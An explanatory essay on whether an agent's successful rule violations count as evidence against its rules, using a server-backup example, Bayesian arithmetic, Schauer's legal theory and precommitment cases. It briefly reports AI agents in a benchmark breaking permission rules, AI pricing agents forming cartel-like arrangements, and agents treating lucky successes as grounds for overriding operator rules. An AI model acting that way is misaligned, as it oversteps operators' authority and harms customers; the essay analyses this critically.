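# Should a learning agent treat its own successful rule violations as evidence against the rules?

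## What does it mean for a success to count against a rule?

People, organisations and machines learn from results by repeating what worked and dropping what did not. Standing rules fit awkwardly into this way of learning, because a standing rule is an instruction for a whole class of cases, and its author means it to hold even when a particular case seems to call for something else. Sooner or later an agent under such a rule breaks it and gets a good result. Statistics, the philosophy of law and decision theory all bear on what the agent may then conclude about the rule. The question is also practical, since software agents now work under standing instructions too.

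Suppose a maintenance agent, human or program, looks after a set of servers, and its operator has given it one rule, to take a backup before every restart. A backup takes 10 minutes. A restart that fails without one destroys 5,000 minutes of other people's work, while a failure with a backup loses almost nothing. The agent skips the backup 20 times and nothing goes wrong, so it has saved 200 minutes. Ten minutes is one five-hundredth of 5,000, so the backup is worth taking if more than one restart in 500 fails, but the agent hasn't been told the failure rate.

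The rationale of a rule is the reason someone adopted it, which here is to prevent a rare but serious loss. The local payoff of an act is the gain or loss that the agent itself observes soon afterward. It excludes effects that are delayed, hidden or borne by others. A successful violation is a breach that gives a better local payoff than compliance would have. Each of the 20 skipped backups qualifies, because the agent saved 10 minutes and turned out not to need the backup.

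A successful violation should be compared with what compliance would have achieved. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that act for patients over long tasks, includes many breaches that ended well. In seven hard simulated worlds, agents reached every required outcome in 52 runs, but none of those runs passed the strict grading. Each world contained one permission that almost all agents missed. When the same model had both kept and broken the rules in the same world, the rule-breaking run took six more steps on average, so the breaches did not save effort. These agents succeeded while breaking a rule, which is weaker evidence against the rule than succeeding because they broke it.

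### Why good rules have harmless breaches

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), describes rules as entrenched generalisations. They are generalisations because they cover a class of cases, such as restarts in general, rather than one particular restart. Each rule has a purpose, which Schauer calls its background justification, and the class almost never matches that purpose exactly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and allows some reckless adults to drive. Schauer calls a rule over-inclusive where it covers cases its purpose does not require, and under-inclusive where it misses cases its purpose does require. A restaurant's ban on dogs is both, since it excludes well-behaved guide dogs and, read literally, allows bears and pigs.

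A 1993 review of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* explains that a ban on dogs rests on the belief that being a dog makes annoying behaviour more likely. The ban therefore excludes many dogs that annoy nobody and misses plenty of annoyance that has nothing to do with dogs. In another review, *Playing By the Rules*, DeCew (1994) stresses that Schauer regards such misfits as an unavoidable result of generalising, not as defects.

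"Entrenched" is the more contentious half of the definition. A decision-maker treats a generalisation as entrenched when she follows it even in cases where it fits its purpose badly. If she drops it whenever the purpose points the other way, she is treating it as a rule of thumb. The standard test case is a ban on vehicles in a park, to which the legal theorist Lon Fuller added a working truck that some citizens want to set up there as a war memorial. Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the ban covered the truck without asking what the ban was for. Schauer replies in an earlier article, *Formalism* (1988), that the ban plainly covers it, even if keeping the truck out does nothing for peace and quiet. On this view, a person who waives the rule whenever its purpose is absent is applying the purpose directly, and the rule has no effect on her decision. DeCew doubts that the wording will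 always settle matters so neatly, because it is hard to say whether roller blades or a baby carriage count as "vehicles" even when it is easy to say which of them disturbs the peace.

For the maintenance agent, a harmless breach is an ordinary event even when the rule is good. Suppose one restart in 100 fails. Skipping the backup then loses 50 minutes on average and saves 10, so the rule saves five times as much time as it takes. Yet 99 out of every 100 breaches will end well. If the agent skips one backup and nothing goes wrong, the operator would have predicted that result.

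Schauer compares people who would revise a rule because it gave the wrong answer once to someone who throws a double six on the first roll and decides that twelve is a more likely total than seven. Procedures should be compared over many cases. One that makes six mistakes in a thousand is better than one that makes ten, even though each of its mistakes, including small ones like a needless backup, will look foolish when it happens.

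Moore (1991), in *Three Concepts of Rules*, objects that the account covers only rules that are means to something else. Some moral rules, such as a ban on killing an innocent person to save others, may be right in themselves, if they exist at all. A good outcome after breaking such a rule would not be the kind of thing that could count against it. Schauer accepts this restriction, and the account still covers the backup rule, which is clearly a means to something else.

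### Belief, conduct and the rule itself

After its 20 skips, the agent might change its belief about the rule's rationale (how often restarts fail), change what it does at the next restart, or try to change the rule. In much everyday learning, a new belief leads to new behaviour without anyone noticing a step between them, but a standing rule makes that step explicit.

Successes do bear on the belief. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who want help getting round a rule, lists ways to break the letter of a rule while respecting its spirit. In one, the person under the rule knows something that its makers did not. The agent could be in that position, perhaps because the operator wrote the rule for older, less reliable machines. Or perhaps the operator knew all along that nearly every restart goes well, and wrote the rule for the few that don't. In that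 case, the agent may learn something from the 20 clean restarts, but the operator would already know it.

Conduct needs more than a shift in belief. An exception is a departure from a rule in one case, decided by the agent that is subject to the rule. Suppose the agent used to think that one restart in 50 fails and now thinks it is one in 100. That halves its estimate of the danger, and the backup is still worth five times what it costs. There is also the matter of why the operator wrote a rule at all, when "back up whenever a restart looks risky" was available. The 1993 review of *Playing by the Rules* credits Schauer with separating the goal behind a rule from the reason for putting that goal in the form of a rule. Here a plausible reason is that a restart about to fail looks like any other. A clean restart shows that this backup was unnecessary, and leaves open whether the agent could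 have known so beforehand. (On Schauer's view a rule also keeps some weight against an exception that looks justified.)

An amendment is a change to the rule itself, made by whoever has authority over it. Schauer illustrates the difference with a police officer who may not conduct electronic surveillance without a court order, except in a few listed emergencies. She meets a case outside the list in which surveillance seems best, all things considered. Schauer accepts that she could reasonably think so, but she is claiming a power to revise the rule, and he is reluctant to give her that power.

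In Moore's summary of Schauer's theory, "No boisterous and annoying dogs allowed" is a different rule from "No dogs allowed". By that standard, an agent that takes backups only when a restart looks risky is following a rule it made itself. One skipped backup might count as an exception, but twenty in a row look more like an unauthorized amendment.

None of this proves that the agent ought to obey. Schauer concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that it may be irrational for anyone to act against her own best judgement once she has taken the value of having rules into account. But he points out that the system's designer may be just as rational to stop her if people in her position tend to misjudge. He calls this the asymmetry of authority. So what the agent should do can differ from what the operator should want it to do, and a run of good results may increase the difference by making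 the agent more confident in its own judgement.

### How much one success moves a belief

Bayesian updating is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It works by comparing hypotheses. Let the agent consider two:

- Restarts are risky: one in 100 fails, and the backup rule is well worth its cost.
- Restarts are safe: one in 1,000 fails, so that skipping the backup costs 5 minutes on average against the 10 it saves, and the rule wastes time.

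The agent starts out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. It skips one backup and the restart goes well. The probability of that was 0.999 if restarts are safe and 0.99 if they are risky. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Here it is 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009. Updating is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

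The successful restart moves the odds to 1.009 to 1, raising the probability that restarts are safe from 50% to about 50.2%. A failed restart would have multiplied the odds by 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1, and lowered the probability to about 9%.

A likelihood ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis in the numerator, a ratio below 1 favours its rival, and a ratio of exactly 1 is neutral, according to Fuggetta's *Hume's Likelihood Ratios*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence influences the final probabilities only through these ratios. The size of the agent's saving, whether 10 minutes or 100, is therefore no evidence about how often restarts fail. It matters later, when the agent decides what to do. The encyclopedia's main article, *Inductive Logic*, describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining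 its competitors, and one clean restart hardly undermines the hypothesis that one in 100 fails.

A success therefore counts against a rule to the extent that it was more probable if the rule's rationale is mistaken than if it is sound. A single success after a skipped backup is very slight evidence against the rule. Over repeated successes, the ratios of these two probabilities multiply, provided the restarts are independent.

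### What the rule is for

The ratio depends on what the rule's rationale predicts about the agent's local payoff, which varies a good deal between rationales. The philosopher Robert Nozick begins *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991) by asking what principles are for, and he finds several separate functions. Five kinds of rule matter here.

- Rules that limit risk guard against a rare or severe loss. The backup before a restart is one.
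- Rules that save thinking spare the agent from weighing every case. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, mention a person who pays cash whenever the bill is under $50.
- Rules that secure cooperation let other people count on the agent. Nozick cites auditors who stick to procedures that outsiders can check, even where other methods would reveal more about a company's finances.
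- Rules that bind a future self protect a plan against later temptation, as when a former smoker allows no cigarette at all, not even a single one late at night.
- Rules that settle who decides keep a question in certain hands, whatever the best answer may be. In Schauer's example, Congress may not raise the minimum age for senators from thirty to thirty-five, even if thirty-five would better serve the aim of having mature ones.

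Counting clean results makes most sense for rules that limit risk, because those rules are justified by how often something goes wrong. A rule that saves thinking is expected from the start to give worse results in some cases. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit say that rules produce many mistakes because they allow no rebuttal, but defend them as a way to reduce the burden of deciding while doing well overall. It is therefore no surprise to find one bill that would have been better paid by card. A fair test would compare results across all the bills and count the time spent deliberating against the case-by-case method.

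*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats some rules as stored answers from longer reasoning about what the people affected would agree to. A good result from breaking such a rule can be a useful hint that the rule is out of date. For example, an "emergency vehicles only" sign may no longer serve its purpose once the emergency is over, and an agent that can go back to the longer reasoning can notice this from the change in circumstances. The fact that someone drove past the sign without trouble is much weaker evidence that the rule is out of date.

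For the remaining kinds of rules, the likelihood ratio of a local success can be 1 or very close to it. An auditor who abandons the checkable procedure and finds more fraud has done a better audit that day, but we would expect that whether or not investors need the procedure in order to trust auditors. Similarly, one cigarette does a former smoker no visible harm, whether or not the ban is wise. Some rules exist precisely because breaking them benefits the person who breaks them, or is rewarding at the moment of temptation. For rules about who decides, a good outcome is no evidence of a right to decide. Schauer argues that even if Congress could improve the Constitution by rewriting it, it would not follow that Congress should be allowed to.

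One rule can also serve several of these purposes at once. The backup rule guards against a failed restart, but it may also give a colleague on another team a restore point she relies on, and let the operator decide how much of other people's work to put at risk. Twenty clean restarts are evidence about the failure rate, but not about the colleague's plans or whose decision it was to take the risk.

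## How much does a run of successes prove?

Bayesian updating can quantify what the agent's 20 clean restarts show about the failure rate. Starting from even odds favors the agent's case against the rule, because operators usually have some reason for the rules they write. Suppose instead that the agent starts out 90% sure of the rule's rationale, that one restart in 100 fails. It gives the other 10% to the rival hypothesis, which is now that only one in 10,000 fails. For simplicity, the agent considers only these two rates.

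### The backup example in full

The odds that restarts are safe begin at 1 to 9. A restart goes well with probability 0.9999 if restarts are safe and 0.99 if they are risky, so the likelihood ratio for one clean restart is 0.9999 / 0.99, which is exactly 1.01. Twenty clean restarts multiply the odds by 1.01 twenty times over, or by about 1.22:

new odds = (1 to 9) × 1.22 = 1.22 to 9

Twenty successes have lowered the probability that restarts are risky by two percentage points, to 9 / (9 + 1.22), or about 88%.

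The agent can decide about the next restart without settling which hypothesis is true. It needs only its average estimate of the failure rate, in which each hypothesis counts in proportion to its probability:

0.88 × 1% + 0.12 × 0.01% ≈ 0.88%

At that rate, skipping a backup saves 10 minutes but loses an average of 44 (0.88% of 5,000). Skipping saves time overall only if the rate is below one in 500, or 0.2%.

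The average estimate reaches 0.2% when the agent's belief in the rationale has dropped to 19.2%, since 0.192 × 1% + 0.808 × 0.01% = 0.2%. The odds that restarts are safe are then about 4.21 to 1. The agent started with odds of 1 to 9, so they must grow by a factor of 4.21 × 9, or about 37.9. Each clean skip multiplies them by 1.01, and log(37.9) / log(1.01) = 365.3, so the agent needs 366 clean skips.

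| Clean skips | Belief in the rationale | Average estimate of the failure rate | Average loss from one more skip, against 10 minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.90% | 45 minutes |
| 20 | 88% | 0.88% | 44 minutes |
| 100 | 77% | 0.77% | 39 minutes |
| 200 | 55% | 0.56% | 28 minutes |
| 300 | 31% | 0.32% | 16 minutes |
| 366 | 19% | 0.199% | 9.9 minutes |

The number of clean skips needed depends heavily on the starting belief, with 145 for an agent that began at 50% and 607 for one that began at 99%. A single failure divides the odds by 100, which cancels about 463 clean skips. If the rationale is correct, the agent will probably never reach 366 clean skips, because only about one run in 40 of that length is free of failures.

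### An agent that averages its payoffs

A simpler learner keeps a running average of each option's results and picks the option with the higher average. Its first skipped backup saves 10 minutes compared with complying, so its average for skipping is 10 minutes, and it prefers skipping from then on. After 20 clean skips the average is still 10 minutes, because the 5,000-minute loss hasn't happened yet.

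If one restart in 100 fails, the true average is a loss of 40 minutes per skip, because each skip gains 10 minutes but failures lose an average of 50. About 82 in 100 such agents would still complete 20 skips without a failure and see an average gain of 10 minutes. An agent whose 20th skip failed would see its average fall to minus 240 minutes. It would then probably stop skipping for good, even if restarts were in fact safe and it had been unlucky.

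Both agents have the same 20 results. The Bayesian agent is more cautious because it also uses what the operator believed about restarts and how bad a failure would be, and neither of these appears in the payoffs so far.

### The rule of three

An agent that prefers not to rely on a starting belief can use a shortcut from classical statistics when its record has no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons, quotes the rule from the statistician Hanley: if none of n patients had the event, we can be 95% confident that its chance is at most 3/n. This limit is approximately the failure rate p at which n trials without a failure would have a 5% probability. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a value close to 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

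For 20 clean skips, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15% (the exact figure is 13.9%), so the agent's record is compatible with a failure rate of one in eight, far worse than the operator feared. The agent would need 3 / 0.002 = 1,500 clean skips to bring the bound down to 0.2%.

The figures of 1,500 and 366 are answers to different questions. The rule of three is used to find which failure rates the data alone can exclude, while the Bayesian calculation gives the best single estimate based on everything the agent knows. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that an upper bound is the wrong number to use in a decision about a single case. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the parents had taken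 the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, they would have put the probability that she had the disorder at 1.8%. With the average estimate, the probability was 5.3%. The upper bound, though supposedly conservative, overstated the chance of a false alarm and so understated the chance that she had the disorder.

By this argument, 366 is the relevant number for the agent, provided that its starting beliefs are reasonable. But Winkler and colleagues also show that after zero failures the answer depends heavily on the starting beliefs, even if they are ones that statisticians regard as neutral. They use beta distributions, a standard family of starting beliefs that can be read as a count of imaginary earlier cases. The average estimate is then the total number of failures divided by the total number of restarts, counting both the imaginary cases and the agent's own.

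Suppose the operator's "one in 100" carries as much weight as seeing one failure in 100 earlier restarts. The agent's average estimate then drops below 0.2% after just over 400 skips without a failure. If the operator had watched 10 failures in 1,000 restarts, it would take just over 4,000. If the figure was a hunch, with the weight of a tenth of a failure in 10 restarts, it would take just over 40. The starting estimate is 1% in all three cases, so an agent that wants to know how much its record proves should ask the operator where the figure came from.

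### Why the record is weaker than it looks

These calculations treat every restart as a fair test of the rule. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. Twenty restarts of the same server on the same night, with the same software, are closer to one independent test than to 20.

An agent that chooses when to break a rule will tend to choose easy cases. Suppose nine in ten restarts are routine and fail once in 1,000, while the rest follow a hardware change and fail about once in 11. The overall failure rate is still one in 100, as the operator thought. If the agent skips backups only before routine restarts, 366 clean skips will lower its belief in the rationale to 87%, whereas the same number from a fair sample of all restarts would have lowered it to 19%. The agent has learned something about routine restarts but almost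 nothing about restarts after a hardware change, which are the main reason for the rule.

Harm that appears late or falls on someone else has a similar effect. If the agent notices only one loss in ten, because the others show up weeks later or on a colleague's machine, then 366 apparently clean skips leave its belief at about 86%. If it would never hear of a loss at all, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the record is no evidence either way, however long it gets. This could happen in the backup example, since the 5,000 minutes of lost work belong to other people.

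An agent with a longer and less perfect record may believe that it has learned from its few failures and now knows when skipping is safe. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, show how easily such a record can mislead. They simulated 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure, so there was nothing to learn, and got six failures. When they ran a standard regression, which predicts each result from the number of earlier successes and failures, each failure appeared to make later ones significantly less likely. The method tends to produce this result by construction, because every stretch between two failures is a series of successes that ends in one failure. When Bennett and Snyder applied a sounder method to liver transplants, they found little evidence that anyone had learned from failure.

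### When a failure removes the agent

Some failures destroy both the agent and its record. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents that each skip 20 backups, and each skip has a one in 100 chance of losing data. The operator deletes every agent that loses data, along with its logs. About 818 agents remain, and their logs show more than 16,000 skips without a failure. The surviving logs would be just as clean at any other failure rate, so someone who reads only those logs learns nothing about the rate. Statisticians call this survivorship bias. To estimate the rate, the reader would also need to know how many agents were deleted.

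It is harder to say what a surviving agent should conclude from its own record. Philosophers and risk researchers have debated this for disasters that could have ended human life. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, claim that the historical record makes such disasters look rarer than they are, because nobody would be left to study a history that contained a fatal one. In their example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among the histories that still contain people, only one in 11 includes the eruption (0.05 / 0.55), so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would infer. For disasters that nobody could survive, they say we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom,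 had already made a similar point about life on Earth having survived for nearly four billion years. If this is right, an agent that could not have survived a failure can learn little or nothing from never having failed.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence of a low eruption rate, because if deadly eruptions were common, there would probably be no people left. This cancels the distortion that Ćirković and colleagues describe, so a long record is a fair guide after all. For example, suppose people survive 11 periods with exactly one eruption. That history is about 72 times as probable if the chance of an eruption is one in 11 per period as it is if the chance is one in two. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption is the same on both hypotheses, so it drops out of the comparison.

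Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's geology from a safe distance. Unlike a human, the Martian could have found a dead planet, but both are looking at the same facts, so it is hard to see why their estimates should differ. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online post, reaches the same conclusion more tentatively, because so many capable people accept the original argument. *Anthropically Blind*, another post, also favours ordinary Bayesian updating. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the problem arises for any set of things that a selection process may have filtered, not just for observers.

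The critics seem to be right, and their argument depends on how someone found the record. Thomas contrasts two groups of ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are good evidence for the diet if a researcher picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them reached 100, but no evidence if the researcher went looking for centenarians. An agent that started skipping backups and is still running is like the people picked when young. Its 20 clean skips lower its belief in the rationale to 88%, just as they would if failures were harmless to the agent. An operator who searches the logs for the agent with the best record is like the researcher who went looking for centenarians.

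Fatal failures still cause a practical problem, because they eliminate the agents that have evidence for the rule. Of 1,000 agents under a sound backup rule, about 25 would get through 366 skipped backups without a failure. All 25 would conclude, by correct arithmetic, that the rule wastes time.

### What a near-miss adds

A record without failures may still contain warnings. Meier (2015), in *Lessons Learned and Murphy's Corollary*, describes how test pilots at a hang-glider company began landing on top of the hill to avoid driving back up from the valley. Meier made about 1,500 such landings over more than fifteen years before losing control in turbulence and crashing. On many earlier approaches, Meier had felt turbulence close to the ground and thought the landing might end badly, but decided afterwards that there had been no problem. Other pilots had crashed there too, and Meier had blamed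 their technique. The title's "corollary" is the belief that if nothing went wrong, nothing could have gone wrong.

By the rule of three, 1,500 clean landings put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.2% per landing. That would be low enough to justify skipping a backup, but it is poor assurance when a failure can kill the pilot and the pilot keeps landing. Meier points out that 18 decisions, each with a 99% chance of success, have a 17% chance of at least one failure, about the same as one round of Russian roulette.

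An agent can learn more from how close its rule violations came to failing than from the fact that they succeeded. Suppose a rule forbids restarts on the rationale that one in 100 fails, and the alternative is that only one in 10,000 does. Suppose also that a restart always hangs before it fails, and that nine hangs in ten clear up by themselves. Then one restart in 10 hangs if the rationale is right, and one in 1,000 if it is wrong. A hang that clears is therefore 100 times as probable if restarts are risky, which makes it as strong a piece of evidence as an actual failure. If the agent starts out 90% confident in the rationale, nineteen smooth restarts and one cleared hang should raise its confidence to about 99%, while twenty smooth restarts should lower it to about 53%. An agent that records all of these simply as successes will end up at 88% either way.

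A near-miss can also be reassuring. If the agent already knew that one restart in 10 hangs, and was unsure only how often a hang ends in loss, then each hang that clears is slight evidence of safety. Likewise, in the model of Ćirković and colleagues, when nobody knows how deadly a type of disaster is, the more such disasters people have survived, the less deadly they probably are. So a near-miss should raise the agent's estimate of risk if it shows that danger arises more often than the agent thought, and lower it if the agent expected the danger and learns that escape is easier than it had assumed.

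### Judging a decision by its result

After a run of good results, the agent may also come to think that each decision to break a rule was a good one. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people judge decisions by their results even when the results are irrelevant. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no showed the bias too.

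Twenty students is a small sample, but the result has been replicated. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of the case. The gap in ratings between successful and failed decisions was 0.77 standard deviations for one type of decision-maker and 1.1 for the other. It was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count.

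The participants knew the odds, so they could learn nothing about the decision from its outcome. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be informative when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because a good result is then some evidence of good information. An operator who discovers 20 skips that caused no problems might reasonably wonder whether the agent had checked the disks first. The agent can't reason this way about itself, because it already knows whether it checked.

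People can also learn from outcomes when they make a series of similar decisions. Drawing cards from an unknown deck helps show how many are red, whereas drawing from an ordinary deck and replacing each card reveals nothing new. In another of their experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card was red. In one version, the classmate won with a mystery deck, then switched to an ordinary deck and won again. Switching was a mistake because the first red card was evidence in favor of the mystery deck. Yet 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them, and only one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, so that switching was sensible after the first loss, 12 became less willing and three more willing. The students judged the classmate by luck and mostly overlooked what the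 first card showed about the deck.

Researchers have disputed when it is reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when doing so is justified and criticised other research for failing to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. An example of this fallacy is "good decisions usually turn out well, and this one turned out well, so it was probably good".

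If good decisions turn out well more often than bad ones, a good result is some evidence of a good decision, but the evidence may be very weak. Suppose one restart in 100 fails. Taking a backup before a restart then ends well practically every time, and skipping it ends well 99 times in 100. A good result therefore favours the wise choice over the foolish one by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* draws a similar distinction in ethics. Judging by results can be the best way to improve performance, but expected value at the time of the decision is the better standard where people have strong prior knowledge or cannot risk repeated trial and error. Both conditions apply to the backup rule.

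### When successes are strong evidence

A run of successes can refute a rule's rationale quickly if the rationale predicts frequent failures. Suppose the operator has a second rule, to stop incoming traffic before a restart, because otherwise the server crashes half the time. The agent again starts out 90% sure of that crash rate, and the alternative is again a failure rate of one in 10,000. Ten restarts under full traffic without a crash would lower its confidence to below 1%.

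The rarer the predicted failure, the more clean breaches an agent needs. To go from 90% belief in a rule's rationale to 10%, it needs seven if the rationale predicts failure in one breach out of two, 42 for one in 10, 442 for one in 100, and about 4,900 for one in 1,000.

The failures must also be prompt and visible. A crash under full traffic happens within seconds, where the agent can see it, so each clean restart is a completed test. If the damage took a month to appear, ten clean restarts in a week would not yet be evidence of anything. The restarts must also include the kind the operator was worried about, such as those at the busiest time of day. If these conditions hold, the agent can estimate the probability that it would have seen trouble by now if the operator were right. For the traffic rule, that probability is more than 99.9% after ten breaches, so the agent has a good case to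 take to the operator. For the backup rule, it is 18% after 20 breaches.

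## What if the rule exists because breaking it pays?

An operator who forbids restarts under full traffic expects violations to go badly, so violations that go well are evidence against the rule. But an operator who limits how often each agent may use a shared service expects extra requests to benefit the agent that sends them. Nobody would bother to forbid them otherwise. When an agent breaks this limit and benefits, it confirms one of the operator's reasons for having the limit.

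### A limit on a shared service

Suppose ten agents share a database, and the operator allows each of them a fixed number of requests per hour. An extra request saves its sender 5 minutes but slows the database, which delays each of the ten agents, sender included, by 1 minute. The sender therefore gains 4 minutes overall, but the group loses 5, because the delays add up to 10 minutes. If all ten agents send an extra request, each saves 5 minutes and loses 10, ending up 5 minutes worse off than if everyone had kept to the limit.

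Now suppose the limit is pointless because the database has enough spare capacity that an extra request slows nobody down. The sender then gains 5 minutes overall. Breaking the limit benefits the sender whether the limit is sound or pointless, so that benefit alone has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. An agent that records only whether it benefited from each breach could send a thousand extra requests and learn nothing about whether the limit is sound.

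The sender does gain less from a breach if the limit is sound (4 minutes) than if it is pointless (5 minutes). If results never varied, an agent that knew both figures could tell from one breach whether the limit was sound. But suppose the sender's result varies around its average with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the agent starts out 90% sure that the limit is sound. If the limit is in fact pointless, the agent needs about 220 breaches to lower that probability to 10%. The difference is harder to detect in a larger group. If the same 10 minutes of delay is spread over 1,000 agents, each loses a hundredth of a minute. The sender then gains 4.99 minutes if the limit is sound, instead of 5, and needs about 2.2 million breaches to reach the same 10%.

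The other agents' records provide better evidence. An extra request loses the group as a whole 5 minutes if the limit is sound and gains it 5 if the limit is pointless, so the sign of the group's result distinguishes the two cases. If an operator adds up all ten records, which fluctuate independently, about 22 breaches can show the operator what the sender learns from 220.

The sender may keep sending extra requests even after the others start to copy it. The table shows the sender's net gain or loss, in minutes, from one extra request.

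| Other agents breaking the limit | Result if it complies | Result if it breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +4 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 9 | −9 | −5 |

In every row, the agent does 4 minutes better by breaking the limit than by complying, so every breach is a successful violation, including the ten in the last row that leave everyone worse off. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Once the agent's own result has fallen from +4 to −5, the agent has good evidence that the limit was sound, but it still gains by breaking it.

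A rule of this kind can still be a bad one. Members of a cartel agree not to undercut each other, though each could profit by doing so, and some AI pricing agents have settled into similar arrangements in experiments. Customers are better off when a cartel's agreement collapses, but a member's profit from undercutting the others isn't evidence for or against keeping the agreement.

### What the tempted agent knows

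A single agent can have the same problem with its future self. Precommitment means restricting one's later choices because one expects temptation or pressure to choose differently. Philosophers and economists discuss it through a few standard cases, which differ in what the agent has learned by the time it wants to break the commitment.

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) recounts, he tells his companions to tie him to the mast and to resist his attempts to get free. When the singing starts, he learns how beautiful it is and wants to go to it. He expected both, and neither has any bearing on the danger. In Homer's version, the Sirens also promise that sailors who stop to listen will go home wiser. Ulysses would hear the same promise whether it was true or false, so hearing it is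 no evidence that it is true.

Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* describes a traveller whose car breaks down in a desert at night. The only other driver around will take him home for a large reward, but the traveller can't pay until he gets there, and the driver can tell whether he means to. If the traveller knows he will refuse once he is home, he can't promise sincerely, and the driver leaves him behind. A traveller who does get home knows that paying won't make him any safer, but he already knew in the desert that this would be the case. His safe arrival doesn't show that the promise was unnecessary, since he got home because the driver believed it.

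In *The Toxin Puzzle*, the philosopher Kavka (1983) drops the driver and makes the reward depend only on an intention. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money is in your account by 10 a.m. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. By the afternoon you will know whether you were paid, and drinking won't change that. Kavka concludes that you would find it very hard to form the intention, because intentions depend on reasons to act and you can foresee the night before that you will have no reason to drink.

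In Kavka's story, your son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests precommitting, for example by signing a contract to give everything to your least favourite political party if you don't drink. Your daughter, a lawyer, reads the small print and finds that the billionaire has ruled out all such arrangements, so you have to rely on intention alone.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same structure in government. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. People know that a government that always does what is best in the circumstances will protect any houses they build, so they build them. The government is then right that building the dams is the better option. Patents work similarly. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone copy it, but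 inventors who expect this have less reason to invent.

Kydland and Prescott's central example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, and that the government considers inflation of x% as harmful as x²/8 points of unemployment. If people expect no inflation, the government does best by creating 2%, which lowers unemployment by 1 point and does only half a point of harm. Once people come to expect 2%, unemployment returns to its old level, but the half-point of harm remains. Going back to zero would now raise unemployment by a point, so the government stays at 2%. If the government had been bound to keep prices stable, unemployment would have been the same, with no inflation.

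This result arises even though Kydland and Prescott's policymaker understands the economy and takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, adds that the result doesn't require conflicting interests, since it holds in a society where all households are identical. The background paper for the economics Nobel Prize (2004), which Kydland and Prescott shared, calls the underlying difficulty a time consistency problem, in which the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.

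A government that breaks its rule on prices with a first burst of surprise inflation succeeds, since unemployment falls as it hoped. If it concluded from this that the rule was too strict, it would be treating the temptation that made the rule necessary as evidence against it.

In several of these cases, the agent has already benefited from its commitment by the time it is tempted to break it. The traveller is already home, and the million is already in the bank. An agent that counts only what happens after the breach will miss the commitment's value, because the commitment is what gave it the choice in the first place.

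### Should a rational agent keep the commitment?

People on different sides of this debate can agree that the gain from breaking the rule was predictable and is no reason to think the original plan was a mistake. They disagree about what the agent should do when it has the chance to break the rule.

On the standard view, a rational agent reconsiders at every step and does whatever has the best consequences from there on, so the traveller keeps his money once he is home. If he can foresee that choosing this way will leave him in the desert, he should try to bind himself in advance, as Ulysses did with ropes, perhaps through a contract with a penalty. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, objects that this theory reduces every rule to a "maxim", advice that is open to revision whenever following it is disadvantageous. People who think this way must settle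 for a second-best outcome, since ropes and contracts use up resources and are not always available.

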